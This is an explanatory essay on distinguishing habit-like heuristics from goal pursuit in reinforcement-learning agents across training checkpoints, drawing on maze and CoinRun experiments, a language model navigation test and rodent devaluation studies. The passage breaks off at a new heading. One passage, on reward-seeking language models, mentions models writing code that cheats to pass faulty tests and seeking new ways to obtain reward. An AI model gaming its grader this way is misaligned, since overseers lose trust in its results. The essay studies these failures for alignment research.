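# Telling heuristic-driven from goal-driven behaviour at successive training checkpoints

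## Why training performance cannot tell a heuristic from a goal

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program, or agent, observes a situation and acts. It then receives a number, the reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the agent so that actions which led to more reward become more likely. Developers train game-playing programs and robot controllers this way, and now large language models as well. High reward shows that the agent acts well in the situations it trained on, but doesn't show what its behaviour depends on. An agent that always finds the exit of a building may have learned habits that happen to end at the exit, or it may steer towards the exit and would find it in a building it had never entered. Researchers want to find out which explanation is right during training, when they can still change what the agent learns.

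### Policies, rewards and checkpoints

An agent's policy is the rule that maps its observations to probabilities over its actions. In current systems, a neural network computes the policy, and training adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that determine what it computes. An episode is one attempt at the task, and its return is the total reward, usually with later rewards counting for less. A level is one particular situation the agent can face, such as one maze, and the training distribution specifies which levels come up in training and how often. Regret is the gap between the best achievable expected return and the policy's expected return, so a policy with no regret on the training distribution achieves the best possible expected return there.

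A checkpoint is a copy of the network's parameters saved at one point in training. Researchers can load it later, run it on levels they design and inspect the network as it runs.

A checkpoint that scores well may have learned a contextual heuristic, a proxy goal or a broad objective. A contextual heuristic is a learned rule that ties an action to features of familiar situations without tracking whether any outcome comes about. A broad objective is an outcome that the policy tracks and adjusts its actions to reach across many situations, including new ones. A proxy goal lies between these two. It is also an outcome that the policy pursues, but the wrong one, which coincided with the rewarded outcome during training.

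A broad objective in this sense does not require planning. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), use a stricter definition, in which a policy must choose its behaviour by predicting whether it will lead to favoured outcomes. Their clearest example is PlaNet, an agent that generates many possible action sequences, predicts where each would lead and estimates the reward. They left open whether networks without such an explicit procedure do something equivalent internally.

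Real policies need not fit any one of these descriptions. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied a finished network whose training mazes always had the cheese in the top-right region. In new mazes with the cheese elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the old corner. They could predict which it would do in 82.4% of cases from three distances in the maze, such as the straight-line distance from the point of decision to the cheese. Always guessing "cheese" would have been right in 71.4%. This moderate gain indicates that features of the maze influenced which goal the network pursued, though the three distances are far from a full explanation. Quintin Pope and Alex Turner had already proposed a similar picture for people. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for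 Human-Compatible AI, says they treat values as influences on decisions that past rewards formed and that particular contexts activate.

### Three rules in a corridor

An invented example shows why the score is no help. A corridor has eleven cells, numbered from left to right. The agent enters by a side door, which stays visible, and earns a reward of 1 on reaching an object. In every training episode the door is at cell 1, 2 or 3 and the object lies at cell 11, against the right-hand wall. Here are three rules that a network might have learned:

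- Always move right (a contextual heuristic).
- Go to the wall farther from the door (a proxy goal).
- Go to the reward object (the intended objective).

In training, all three rules produce the same steps in every episode and earn full reward, so their returns are equal and their regret is zero. The reward record therefore cannot be used to tell them apart, however many episodes it covers. The rules produce different steps only in corridors that training did not include.

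| New layout | Always move right | Go to the wall farther from the door | Go to the reward object |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: door at cell 10, object at cell 1 | Right; no reward | Left; reward | Left; reward |
| B: door at cell 4, object at cell 1 | Right; no reward | Right; no reward | Left; reward |
| C: door at cell 8, object at cell 11 | Right; reward | Left; no reward | Right; reward |

No single layout separates all three rules, since the agent can only go left or right. Layouts A and B together separate them. An agent that goes right in both is following the habit, one that goes left in A and right in B is seeking the far wall, and one that goes left in both is seeking the object.

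That reading depends on the list of candidates being complete. A fourth rule, which goes to the object if it is within four cells and otherwise moves right, also earns full reward in training. In the new layouts it goes right, left and right, which matches no column of the table. This is the corridor version of a policy with different goals in different contexts, and a tester who had tried only layout B would have mistaken it for the intended objective. No finite set of layouts can rule out every rule of this kind. Adding layouts can rule out more of them, but a layout is useful only if a plausible alternative rule would produce a different action there.

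The corridor also makes the intended objective look simpler than it is. In one dimension, a policy can "go to the object" just by comparing two positions. If the object is behind a barrier with a gap at one side, a policy that only reduces the distance gets stuck, while one that works out a route succeeds. Both policies track the object, but the second does so in a wider range of situations.

The problem can arise even if the proxy goal and the true goal disagree on some training levels. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) calls a level distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the proxy goal there is not optimal for the true goal, and non-distinguishing otherwise. Suppose returns run from 0 to 1, a share α of training levels is distinguishing, and training finds a policy whose average return is within ε of the best possible.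 A policy that pursues the proxy everywhere loses at most α on average, so if α ≤ ε, training can end in such a policy. In the corridor, if one training episode in a thousand had the object behind the agent, "always move right" would still average 0.999. In a new setting where nine episodes in ten were like that, it would average 0.1. The theorem establishes only that this outcome is possible. How likely it is depends on which solutions the training algorithm tends to find, which the paper deliberately leaves out of its proof.

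The same ambiguity affects language models. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model pursuing its grader's approval behaves identically to one pursuing the intended objective whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. Training can also reward unwanted behaviour, such as writing code that cheats to pass a faulty test. The Alignment Forum post *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* argues that the motive then determines how much to worry. A capable model that wants the reward has a reason to find new ways of getting it when they become available, whereas a model with a collection of habits tuned to its training tasks is unlikely to carry out strategies that have no precedent in those tasks.

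### Why a test has to change something

Longer observation in the training corridor would never separate the three rules. Someone has to intervene by moving the door or the object and see whether the action changes to suit. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) bases its definition of an agent on this idea. Roughly, a system counts as an agent if it would follow a different policy if its actions had different effects. The paper contrasts a firm that sets its prices for profit with a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. The rock is optimal for stopping the water, but it would be no different if the pipe were wider. A firm that learned of a change in its customers would probably change its prices.

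In one worked example, a mouse stands on the middle of three squares and chooses left or right. Because of ice, it ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75 and on the opposite side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so choosing right finds it with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and choosing left with probability 0.30. A mouse that wants cheese goes right, as does a mouse with a fixed habit of going right. If the probability that the cheese is on the right drops to 0.1, choosing left finds it with probability 0.70 and choosing right with probability 0.30. Once the mouse learns of the change, it switches to the left if it wants cheese but keeps going right if it is following the habit.

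The condition that the mouse finds out is hard for a checkpoint to meet, because its parameters no longer change. Kenton and colleagues accept the consequence that a trained policy by itself is generally not an agent under their definition, while the training process that produced it is. A test on a checkpoint therefore has to convey the change to the policy through its observations, an edit to its network, or further training. If an experimenter left the object in view and secretly switched off its reward, a frozen policy would walk to it as before, whichever of the three rules it followed, so the lack of a reaction would not be evidence of a habit.

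### Why the stage of training matters

A conclusion about one checkpoint may not hold for the next. In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) followed a network through training as it learned to bring a mouse to cheese on a small open grid. In the run they illustrate, the cheese was in the top-left corner in about a third of episodes and anywhere on the grid in the rest. The early policy moved up or left with equal probability. Later checkpoints headed for the top-left region, passing through the cheese where they could, and still later ones went straight to the cheese. Regret dropped sharply at each change because many training levels had the cheese away from the corner, where the cruder rules did worse. The training corridor has no levels that separate the rules in this way, so a policy could switch from "always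 move right" to "go to the object", or back again, while the training curve stayed flat.

Whether narrow rules should generally come first is in dispute. Dmitry Vaintrob and Nina Panickssery argue that they do in *The Low-Hanging Fruit Prior and sloped valleys in the loss landscape*, a write-up of research from the summer of 2023. The standard training algorithm changes the parameters in whatever direction helps most on the current batch of data. They argue that it therefore tends to collect easy improvements one after another, and to end with a combination of shallow mechanisms where a single deeper one might have been simpler. Suppose two mechanisms each need 10 parameters set correctly and each helps by itself, while a third needs 20 and is useless until all are right. If every parameter had just two settings, blind search would need at most 2 × 1,024 tries to find the first two mechanisms,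 but could need over a million to find the third.

Vaintrob and Panickssery's experiments used supervised learning, in which a network learns from correct answers rather than from reward. A network given images that it could classify by either a digit or a background pattern learned both methods at comparable rates. A corridor policy might likewise acquire a habit of going right alongside some attraction to the object. In a second task, modular addition, the mechanisms often formed in pairs or triples, which the two researchers concede a purely greedy process would not produce.

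The opposing argument is that training reinforces a single goal in every context if the goal applies in all of them, but reinforces a narrow rule only where that rule applies. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, an essay on motives that training might select, gives this as one reason why a single goal "might be favored", though it allows that a patchwork of motives could fit training equally well. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* adds that a goal with fewer restrictions may be simpler to represent, since "follow instructions" is shorter than "follow instructions in English". InstructGPT, a language model trained to follow instructions in English, also followed them in French.

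This second argument is stronger when training is more varied. In the original corridor, "always move right" earns reward in every episode, so the object-seeking rule has no advantage. It would have a large advantage if half the corridors had the object on the left. The two arguments are compatible, since narrow rules could appear early because they are easy to learn, then give way as training includes more situations in which they fail. The mouse on the grid developed in roughly that order, but one small environment is weak evidence for a general law.

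Before reinforcement learning, a language model is pre-trained to predict text, much of which is about people who want things. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) give an example from a model that had only been pre-trained. It continued a story in which Linda asks David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself, and it had David write a lukewarm reference. To write this, they argue, the model must represent what each character believes and wants. They also cite evidence that later training largely reuses such representations. A representation of a goal found at any checkpoint of a reinforcement-learning run, even the first, may therefore be left over from pre-training and have no part in choosing the model's actions. A claim that reinforcement learning instilled a goal thus requires a comparison with the model from before that training.

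At any checkpoint, researchers can observe how the policy behaves in altered situations, examine its activations (the intermediate numbers its network computes), or measure how far its parameters can shift before performance suffers.

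## Test situations in which the heuristic and the goal recommend different actions

Observing behaviour requires the least access of these methods, since the tester only has to run the policy. The main work is building levels where the candidate explanations predict different actions, and ruling out the possibility that the policy failed because it couldn't cope with the level.

### Two sets of levels

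Suppose a mouse has trained in mazes where the cheese was always in the top-left corner. It may have learned to go to the cheese or to go to the corner. To find out which, a tester moves the cheese and checks that the best route to the cheese differs from the best route to the corner. Many mazes fail this check. If the cheese lies on the way to the corner, a corner-seeking mouse reaches it anyway. If walls enclose the cheese, no route earns a reward, so the maze is useless as a test. Mini and colleagues used mazes without loops and kept only those with a "decision square", where the path to the cheese and the path to the corner divide. The tester can then see which way the mouse turns at that square.

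The tester also needs a control set of non-distinguishing levels, here mazes with the cheese in the corner. A policy that fails in both sets is incapable, and its failures are not evidence about its goal. A policy that fails only in the distinguishing levels can find its way through a maze but is following something other than the intended objective. To find out what it is following, the tester scores the same runs again under the proxy goal, giving a point for reaching the corner even though training never did. Abdel Sadek and colleagues scored their policies this way, and the three scores can be read as follows.

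| True return, control levels | True return, distinguishing levels | Proxy return, distinguishing levels | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | The policy cannot do the task |
| High | Low | High | It pursues the proxy goal |
| High | Low | Low | It follows some other rule, or breaks down in unfamiliar layouts |
| High | High | Low or moderate | Its behaviour fits the intended objective |
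| Low | High | Low or moderate | It trained mainly on levels of the distinguishing kind |

The pattern in the last row does occur, although it looks odd. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained policies for one of their tasks entirely on distinguishing levels, the policies did poorly on ordinary levels, which were absent from training.

Comparing control levels with distinguishing levels is fair only if the two sets are about equally hard, and random generation doesn't guarantee that. In the corner mazes that Abdel Sadek and colleagues generated, walls cut the mouse off from the cheese in about 18% of control levels but in only about 7% of distinguishing levels, because a corner is easier to block. A perfect mouse would therefore have scored worse on the control set. A tester can correct for this by computing the best possible return for each maze and measuring how far the mouse falls short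 of it. If the shortest path takes d steps and each step of delay multiplies the reward by 0.999, the best return is 0.999^(d−1), or zero if there is no path. A tester can also build pairs of mazes with the same walls and starting square that differ only in where the cheese is.

### The coin at the end of the level

This kind of experiment goes back to *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021). Goal misgeneralization is a failure in which an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. The paper's best-known example uses CoinRun, a platform game with randomly generated levels. The agent starts on the left and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which earns it a reward of 10. In training the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall, but in the test levels it could be anywhere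 the agent could reach. The trained agent generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level, dodging hazards as competently as before.

They then trained a series of agents, varying the share of training levels that had a randomly placed coin. With a share of just 2%, the agents missed the coin in the test far less often, and larger shares reduced the misses further. All of these agents were fully trained, so the results show how the training mixture affects the final policy, not how a single policy develops during training.

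Langosco and colleagues counted failures of ability, in which an agent died or got stuck in the ordinary levels, separately from pursuit of the wrong goal, in which it reached the end of a test level without the coin. They also worked out how often an agent would pick up an invisible coin, since an agent running to the right sometimes hits the coin by chance. Even agents that had never trained with a moved coin missed it somewhat less often than this baseline predicted, which might indicate a weak attraction to the coin. However, *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper with the same name as the game, reports that its standard agent outperformed the comparison by 3.63% and suggests that the agent may merely have learned to avoid monsters, lava and getting stuck.

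Missing the coin shows that the agent was not seeking it, but the behaviour so far fits both "move right" and "go to the wall at the end". Langosco and colleagues separated these two explanations with a new level whose end wall the agent could pass through. In all 114 cases in which the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept going right, which rules out the wall as its goal. Training also produces a second network output, the critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come. Its estimates were highest when the agent was just short of the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to them. A tester who relied on the critic to identify the agent's goal would therefore have wrongly chosen the wall.

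A distinguishing level can also show which of two descriptions of the rewarded object an agent follows. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It went to the gem in 89% of 102 cases, excluding those where the red line blocked the way. Training had given it no reason to prefer shape to colour. Whether this counts as a wrong goal depends on which property the designers intended the agent to follow, so they need to decide that before the test.

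### How training changes the result

The 2% figure from CoinRun is not a general threshold. Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied the share of distinguishing levels much more finely, from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison. They built three small grid worlds, each 13 squares by 13 with walls on about a quarter of the squares:

- Cheese in the Corner is the task described above. The cheese is in the top-left corner in the ordinary levels and anywhere in the distinguishing ones.
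- In Cheese on a Dish, the cheese and a dish share a square in the ordinary levels and usually have separate squares in the distinguishing ones. Reaching either ends the episode, but only the cheese earns a reward.
- In Keys and Chests, the mouse earns a reward for each chest it opens, and each chest uses up a key. Ordinary levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, so picking up every key is sensible. Distinguishing levels have 10 keys and 3 chests, so it wastes time.

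The first experiments used domain randomisation, a standard training method that draws levels from a fixed mixture. In Cheese in the Corner and in Keys and Chests, the finished policies pursued the proxy unless at least about 10% of the training levels were distinguishing. In Cheese on a Dish, 1% was enough to prevent this. The separate scores support this interpretation, since return on the ordinary levels stayed high and proxy return was high where true return was low. For Keys and Chests, the proxy score was only a rough measure, the average number of keys the mouse was carrying.

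The proxy's prominence also mattered. The mouse's observation was a stack of grids, one marking the cheese's position and six identical ones marking the dish. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues cut the six to one, even the standard method worked fairly well with very small shares of distinguishing levels. A proxy that takes up more of the observation may be easier to learn, so a tester looking for candidate rules should start with the most prominent features that accompanied reward.

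Variety in training can also help even when it doesn't cover every test situation. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that, in a replication of CoinRun, agents trained with the coin anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level could then find it anywhere. Mazes, however, required more variety. Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region at the top right and enlarged the region from one square across to 16. The agents improved as the region grew, but location still influenced them until it was quite large.

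The training method also made a difference. Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared domain randomisation with methods that look for levels where the policy has high regret. A corner-seeking mouse earns nothing when the cheese is elsewhere, so these methods select such levels for more practice. One of them, robust prioritised level replay, stores 4,096 high-regret levels and trains on them repeatedly. Another, ACCEL, also adds slightly altered copies. In Cheese in the Corner, all the regret-based methods led to the right goal when 1% of levels were distinguishing, while domain randomisation needed 10%.

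ACCEL worked at every positive share of distinguishing levels tested, in all three environments, provided it was given the best possible return for each level. A program can compute that return for a small grid, but seldom for a realistic task. When ACCEL instead used an estimate based on the highest return the policy had achieved in each level, it did worse than the standard method in Keys and Chests. High returns were hard to achieve in the distinguishing levels, so the estimate understated how much return the policy was losing there. If the training mixture had no distinguishing levels, the regret-based methods could find them only when alterations to existing levels could create them. Two policies trained on the same mixture may therefore have different goals, and a tester can't work out which goal a policy has from the training levels alone.

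Almost all these results come from the end of training. The exception is an additional experiment in Cheese on a Dish, in which Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the policies every 100 million steps, averaging over three runs. They continued domain randomisation to 1,500 million steps, compared with 200 million in the main experiment. When 0.1% of levels were distinguishing, the policy gradually stopped misgeneralising after 200 million steps. A tester who examined only the 200-million checkpoint would have reported a proxy goal that further training weakened. Extra training helped less as distinguishing levels became rarer, and even the longest runs did not match what most of the regret-based methods had achieved in 200 million steps.

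These curves show only the true return on distinguishing levels. The rise fits a change of goal, but without the proxy return at each point, it could partly reflect a general improvement in navigation. Measurements 100 million steps apart also can't show whether any single run changed suddenly, and averaging over three runs would smooth out sudden changes that happened at different times.

### One network with two destinations

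An average return can also hide differences in how a policy behaves from place to place. Abdel Sadek and colleagues made 122 versions of one maze that differed only in where the cheese was, and found that some finished policies failed at particular cheese positions. The most thoroughly examined case of this kind is the maze network that Mini and colleagues studied. It was one of 15 that Langosco and colleagues had trained, each with the cheese confined to a top-right region of a different size. This network's region was five squares by five.

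Mini and colleagues ran the network once in each of 10,000 mazes. They discarded the mazes with no decision square and those with the cheese still in the old region, which left 5,239. Always guessing the same outcome predicted whether the network would go to the cheese with 71.4% accuracy. Using three distances to make the prediction raised accuracy to 82.4%, which removed somewhat over a third of the errors. The distances were the straight line from the cheese to the top-right corner, and the distance from the decision square to the cheese measured both in steps and in a straight line. The network was less likely to go to the cheese as any of the three increased.

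The researchers started with 11 measurements, many of them closely related. Six predicted the outcome better than always guessing the same result, and of these they kept the three whose effect never changed direction across 2,000 random splits of the data. Removing the distance from the cheese to the corner lowered accuracy to 75.9%, while removing either of the other two left it close to 82%. The model therefore mostly captures how far the cheese was from where it used to be.

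Mini and colleagues conclude that the network has several goals and that the context determines which one it pursues. They point to the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese, which still helped predict the network's choice after they accounted for walking distance. The choices of an efficient cheese-seeker would depend only on walking distance, so they infer that seeing the cheese close by makes the network more likely to pursue it. This is the weakest part of their case, because leaving out the straight-line distance lowered the accuracy of the predictions by only 0.7 percentage points. When they repeated the analysis on 13 of the networks, with about 550 mazes for each, the straight-line distance had no effect in three and a slight effect in the wrong direction in one. The other two measurements had the expected effect in all 13.

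A sceptic could object that the network was simply undertrained, and that it has one goal, the cheese, but an unfinished ability to pursue it, which works near the old region and weakens farther from it. Mini and colleagues can answer the crudest version of this objection, that the network chooses at random between two destinations, because a random choice would not be predictable from the maze. They can also point to the similar pattern in the other networks and to internal channels that track the cheese's position.

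These replies do not fully answer the objection, because an ability that faded with distance would be just as predictable. All the networks had trained for the same 200 million steps, so comparing them can't show what more training would do. Running the same mazes on earlier and later checkpoints of one network would help. If the effect of distance shrank steadily while the training region stayed the same, unfinished learning would be the better explanation, but the case for a stable pair of goals would be stronger if the effect levelled off long before training ended.

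### A language model and a useless key

Language models raise a further problem, since nobody can list the situations in which they learned their habits. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, on navigating grids written out as text. The model saw the whole grid and chose one step at a time. The researchers ran it ten times on each of 300 grids, which varied in size and wall density, and studied only the finished model.

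Their first set of tests altered each grid without changing its difficulty, by reflecting it, rotating it by 90 degrees, transposing it (exchanging rows and columns), or swapping the start with the goal. A habit such as "prefer to go right" leads to the goal in some grids and away from it in their mirror images. They found no statistically significant difference between the original and altered grids in the share of optimal steps or in any other measure of behaviour. They conclude that the model relies on information relevant to the task and not on incidental features of the layout.

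The result is weaker evidence against a directional habit than it appears, because the statistical test is designed to detect a consistent shift in one direction. If the starts and goals in the original grids were placed at random, a model that was better at going right would do worse on some reflected grids and better on others, and the changes would largely cancel. A more sensitive check would test whether results differ more between a grid and its mirror image than between two batches of runs on the same grid.

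A second set of tests, using keys, did find that an irrelevant object influenced the model. In the first grid, a locked door blocked the way and the model had to fetch a key. It succeeded every time, so it could use keys when it needed them. Arghal and colleagues then removed the door and left the key, which was now useless. The model still reached the goal in 98.9% of runs but picked up the key in 17% of them, and 75% of its non-optimal steps were towards the key. In another grid, two equally short paths led to the goal and a useless key lay on one of them. The model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs.

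The two percentages measure different things. With the door gone, fetching the key could require a detour, so a policy that pursued only the goal would have had a reason to leave the key. On the grid with two paths, a model could always take the path with the key without losing any efficiency, so this grid does not meet the strict definition of a distinguishing level. It tests how the model chooses between equally efficient paths, and can reveal a preference too weak to cause a detour.

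The 67.3% should be compared with how often the model took the same path in Arghal and colleagues' control grid, which had the same layout but no key. A model that happened to favour the upper route would give a lopsided result with or without a key. In their main results, the researchers instead report how much the routes in the two grids overlapped, about 66% on average, which they take as a sign that the key changed the model's behaviour substantially. The model succeeded slightly less often with the key, 71.4% against 75.5%, but with about 100 runs in each condition, a gap of that size could easily be chance.

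Arghal and colleagues suggest that GPT-OSS-20B has learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that the goal in its instructions does not always override this association. The key-collecting agents in Keys and Chests behave similarly, but they acquired the habit in a training environment that the researchers had built and could vary. The source of GPT-OSS-20B's habit is a guess, which earlier checkpoints could help to test.

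### Running the test along a training run

To follow a policy through training, the tester fixes both sets of levels before the run starts and tests every saved checkpoint on them. For each checkpoint, the tester records the true return on both sets, the proxy return on the distinguishing levels, and the turn the policy takes at each decision square. The tester also needs a "neither" category, because even the finished maze network sometimes went to neither the cheese nor the corner. A checkpoint's choices in the distinguishing levels mean little if it fails the control levels, as early checkpoints will. Ability keeps improving after the policy passes the control levels, so some researchers use formal scores that account for it.

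Chance differences limit how small a change the tester can detect. With 256 distinguishing levels and a success rate near one half, the standard error is about 3 percentage points. Two checkpoints with the same underlying success rate could then differ by 8 or 9 points if the tester drew new levels for each. Reusing the levels removes some of this noise, because the tester can count the levels on which the choice changed. It does not reduce the variation between training runs, so the tester has to repeat the whole procedure on several runs with different random seeds. Saving checkpoints often also helps, because the tester can test a sparse selection first and then fill in the gaps wherever behaviour changed.

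The test levels must stay out of training, since even a few of them can change what the policy learns. In CoinRun, moving the coin in 2% of training levels made a large difference. Regret-based methods make a leak worse because they select those levels and train on them repeatedly. A policy might also memorise particular layouts and pass the test without learning the objective. Using the test results to choose a checkpoint causes a similar problem. The chosen checkpoint may have scored well partly by luck on those levels, so a fair estimate requires a second, unused set.

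Keeping the test mazes out of training is not enough if training includes others of the same kind. Once some training levels have the cheese away from the corner, a new maze with moved cheese tests whether the policy learned to handle that change, but gives little evidence of what it would do when some other regularity breaks. Developers who discover a proxy goal will often want to train on the levels that exposed it, and they then need a different change for the next test. Langosco and colleagues, for example, followed the moved coin with a wall that the agent could walk through.

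## Goal-swap tests in animals after short and long training

In a goal-swap test, the tester changes a goal's location, its value to the animal, or what the animal believes about it, leaves everything else as it was, and observes whether behaviour follows. For example, the tester might move a mouse's cheese or change whether the mouse still wants it. Psychologists have changed the value of rats' food in this way since the 1980s, and they have compared the results after short and long training. Most trained separate groups of animals for different lengths of time, which is like stopping different training runs at different points. A few tested the same animals twice, which is closer to testing successive checkpoints of one run.

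### Making the food unwanted

A hungry rat that presses a lever for food looks as though it is pressing in order to get the food. It may instead have what psychologists call a habit, a learned link from a stimulus, such as the sight of the lever, to a response. A habit in this sense is a contextual heuristic, since it takes no account of what the response brings. Adams and Dickinson developed the outcome-devaluation test to tell the two apart. De Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, describe the usual procedure:

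1. The experimenter trains the rat to press a lever for food pellets.
2. Away from the lever, the experimenter makes the pellets unwanted, either by letting the rat eat its fill or by giving it a drug, lithium chloride, that makes it feel sick after eating them.
3. The rat returns to the lever, which now delivers nothing, and the experimenter counts how often it presses.

The rat has a reason to press less only if it knows that pressing brings pellets and can take its new dislike of them into account. If its pressing is a habit triggered by seeing the lever, the rat should press as before, because the lever looks the same.

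The third step would fail if the lever still delivered pellets. A rat pressing out of habit would taste the pellet, find it unpleasant, and learn to press less. Within minutes it would behave like a rat that had been pressing to get the food all along. Withholding the pellets prevents this relearning, but rats also press less when pressing brings them nothing, so the experimenter needs a comparison in which the food is still attractive and the lever also delivers nothing.

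A checkpoint's parameters are fixed, so it can't relearn the way a rat does. But a network with a memory, or a language model that reads the results of its earlier actions, can still adjust within an episode, so the tester should withhold the outcome from it too.

Adams found that rats pressed a lever less for devalued food after moderate training but kept pressing after much longer training (overtraining). In *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*, Keramati, Dezfouli and Piray (2011) report that many later studies replicated this result, but that animals choosing between two equally valuable options stay sensitive to devaluation even after extensive training.

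Their mathematical model offers one explanation for both findings. In the model, an animal can estimate an action's value by working through the consequences, which is accurate but slow, or by using a stored estimate, which is fast but somewhat uncertain. Working through the consequences is worthwhile only if the answer might change the animal's choice. While it does so, the animal can't earn reward, and the reward it loses is the average reward per second multiplied by the seconds taken.

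Suppose a rat's stored estimate of the value of pressing a lever is 10, and its estimate for doing something else is 4. Early in training, the true value of pressing is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 20. There is a one-in-five chance that it is below 4, and the rat would then gain 2 on average by finding out and switching. The expected benefit of working out the true value is therefore 0.2 × 2 = 0.4. If this takes two seconds and the rat gets an average reward of 0.1 per second, it gives up 0.2 in reward, so it should work out the value. After long training, the range might have narrowed to between 9 and 11. No value in that range would change the choice, so the rat should rely on its stored estimate. That estimate is still high just after devaluation, because the rat has not yet pressed the lever and received the bad food. When two options are equally good, their estimates continue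 to overlap, so working out the exact values can still change the choice.

The model shows why switching from goal-driven to habitual behaviour could be efficient, but many details depend on its assumptions. For example, Keramati and colleagues assume that the slow method has perfect information, and they accept that this assumption can fail when the environment has just changed.

### Starting from the opposite arm

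An older test changes the animal's starting point in a plus-maze, which has four arms in the shape of a cross. Suppose a rat always starts in the north arm and finds food in the west arm, which is on its right when it reaches the centre. It could have learned to go to a particular place in the room, which psychologists call place learning, or to turn right, which they call response learning. For a probe trial, the experimenter starts the rat in the south arm. The rat now has to turn left to reach the same place, while a right turn takes it into the east arm. The south start is therefore a distinguishing level, in the terms used for mazes above.

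Packard and McGaugh (1996), in *Inactivation of Hippocampus or Caudate Nucleus with Lidocaine*, gave rats four training trials a day for 14 days, and a single probe trial on days 8 and 16. Three minutes before each probe, they injected either saline or lidocaine, an anaesthetic that temporarily silences brain tissue, into the hippocampus or the caudate nucleus. The rats' predominant choices were as follows.

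| Injection before the probe | Day 8 | Day 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Salt water | Same place | Same turn |
| Lidocaine in the hippocampus | No preference | Same turn |
| Lidocaine in the caudate nucleus | Same place | Same place |

As training continued, untreated rats (first row) switched from going to the place to making the turn. More surprisingly, rats that would normally have made the habitual turn by day 16 went to the old place when the caudate nucleus was silenced (bottom right). They still knew where the food was, but that knowledge no longer controlled their choice unless the competing mechanism was silenced.

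A behavioural test on a late checkpoint could miss a goal representation in the same way. A researcher could also make the opposite mistake by finding that the rat knew the place on day 16 and wrongly concluding that this knowledge was directing its behaviour. Determining which mechanism controls behaviour requires intervening on the system as well as reading its internal representations.

The timing of the change depended on more than the amount of practice. Mark Packard describes a follow-up experiment in an encyclopedia article, *Place Versus Response Learning Revisited in the Brain*. He injected rats with glutamate, a chemical that nerve cells use to signal each other, after early training sessions. Rats that received it in the hippocampus still chose the place on day 16, while those that received it in the caudate nucleus were already making the habitual turn on day 8.

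A rat that goes to the same place in the probe may be after the food, or it may be drawn to the west arm for its own sake. Devaluation can separate these explanations. Goodman (2021), in *Place vs. Response Learning*, reviews experiments that combined the probe with devaluation and reports that place learning is sensitive to devaluation, while response learning is relatively insensitive.

The combination also produced a mixed case. In one experiment that Goodman describes, experimenters trained mice until they mostly made the habitual turn, then paired the food with nausea. The mice still ran for the food from the usual starting arm, but from the opposite arm they made the habitual turn less often than before. Devaluation had apparently affected them, but the effect appeared only in the unfamiliar situation. A tester who used only the usual arm would have called the behaviour purely a habit.

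Nor do rats always change from place to turn. Goodman lists many conditions that affect which they prefer:

- Rats favour the place when there are plenty of landmarks around the maze and the turn when there are few.
- Stress favours the turn.
- In one study, giving rats a memory task to do at the same time prevented the change.
- Some recent evidence finds the change only in males, with females' preference depending on their oestrogen levels.
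- In mazes filled with water, rats often start with no preference, or start with the turn and change to the place later.

The last of these reverses the classic order, possibly because swimming is stressful at first. Predicting an animal's strategy therefore requires knowing the conditions as well as the length of training.

### Longer training in people

The overtraining effect has been much harder to find in people. De Wit and colleagues tried to show it five times between 2011 and 2016, using four kinds of task, and failed each time. In the first experiment, 74 students learned to avoid electric shocks that were unpleasant but not painful. A white rectangle on the left of a screen warned of a shock to the left wrist, which the student could cancel by pressing a left-hand pedal within 750 milliseconds. The right side worked the same way, and a rectangle in the centre meant that no shock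 was coming. One group of 36 students had 6 training trials, and the other 38 had 99.

The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist and told the student that this wrist would receive no more shocks. Nine test trials followed, three for each position of the rectangle. Pressing the pedal for the disconnected wrist indicated habit. The other wrist stayed connected, so the students still had a reason to press its pedal, although the experimenters secretly delivered no shocks during the test. Afterwards, each student rated from 0 to 100 how sure they had been that the disconnected wrist was safe. Students who had practised 16 times as much showed no stronger habit.

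The first experiment is weak evidence against habits in general, because even the longer training lasted only about a quarter of an hour, at a little over nine seconds a trial. The last two experiments are harder to dismiss, because they closely followed the one published success, a 2009 study by Tricomi and colleagues. In that study, people pressed keys for two snacks, ate one until they were full, and then could press again. Those who had trained for three days were less sensitive to the change than those who had trained for one. The study had 31 participants and found a large standardised effect of 0.78. De Wit and colleagues chose groups of at least 24, which gave them roughly an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.40, so they could still have missed a smaller one.

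Two later teams, led by Pool and by Gera, also failed to reproduce the difference between one and three days. Most people in both groups kept pressing for the snack they had just filled up on. Both teams concluded that the task creates habits within one day, leaving little room for further training to have an effect.

### When the swap does not take hold

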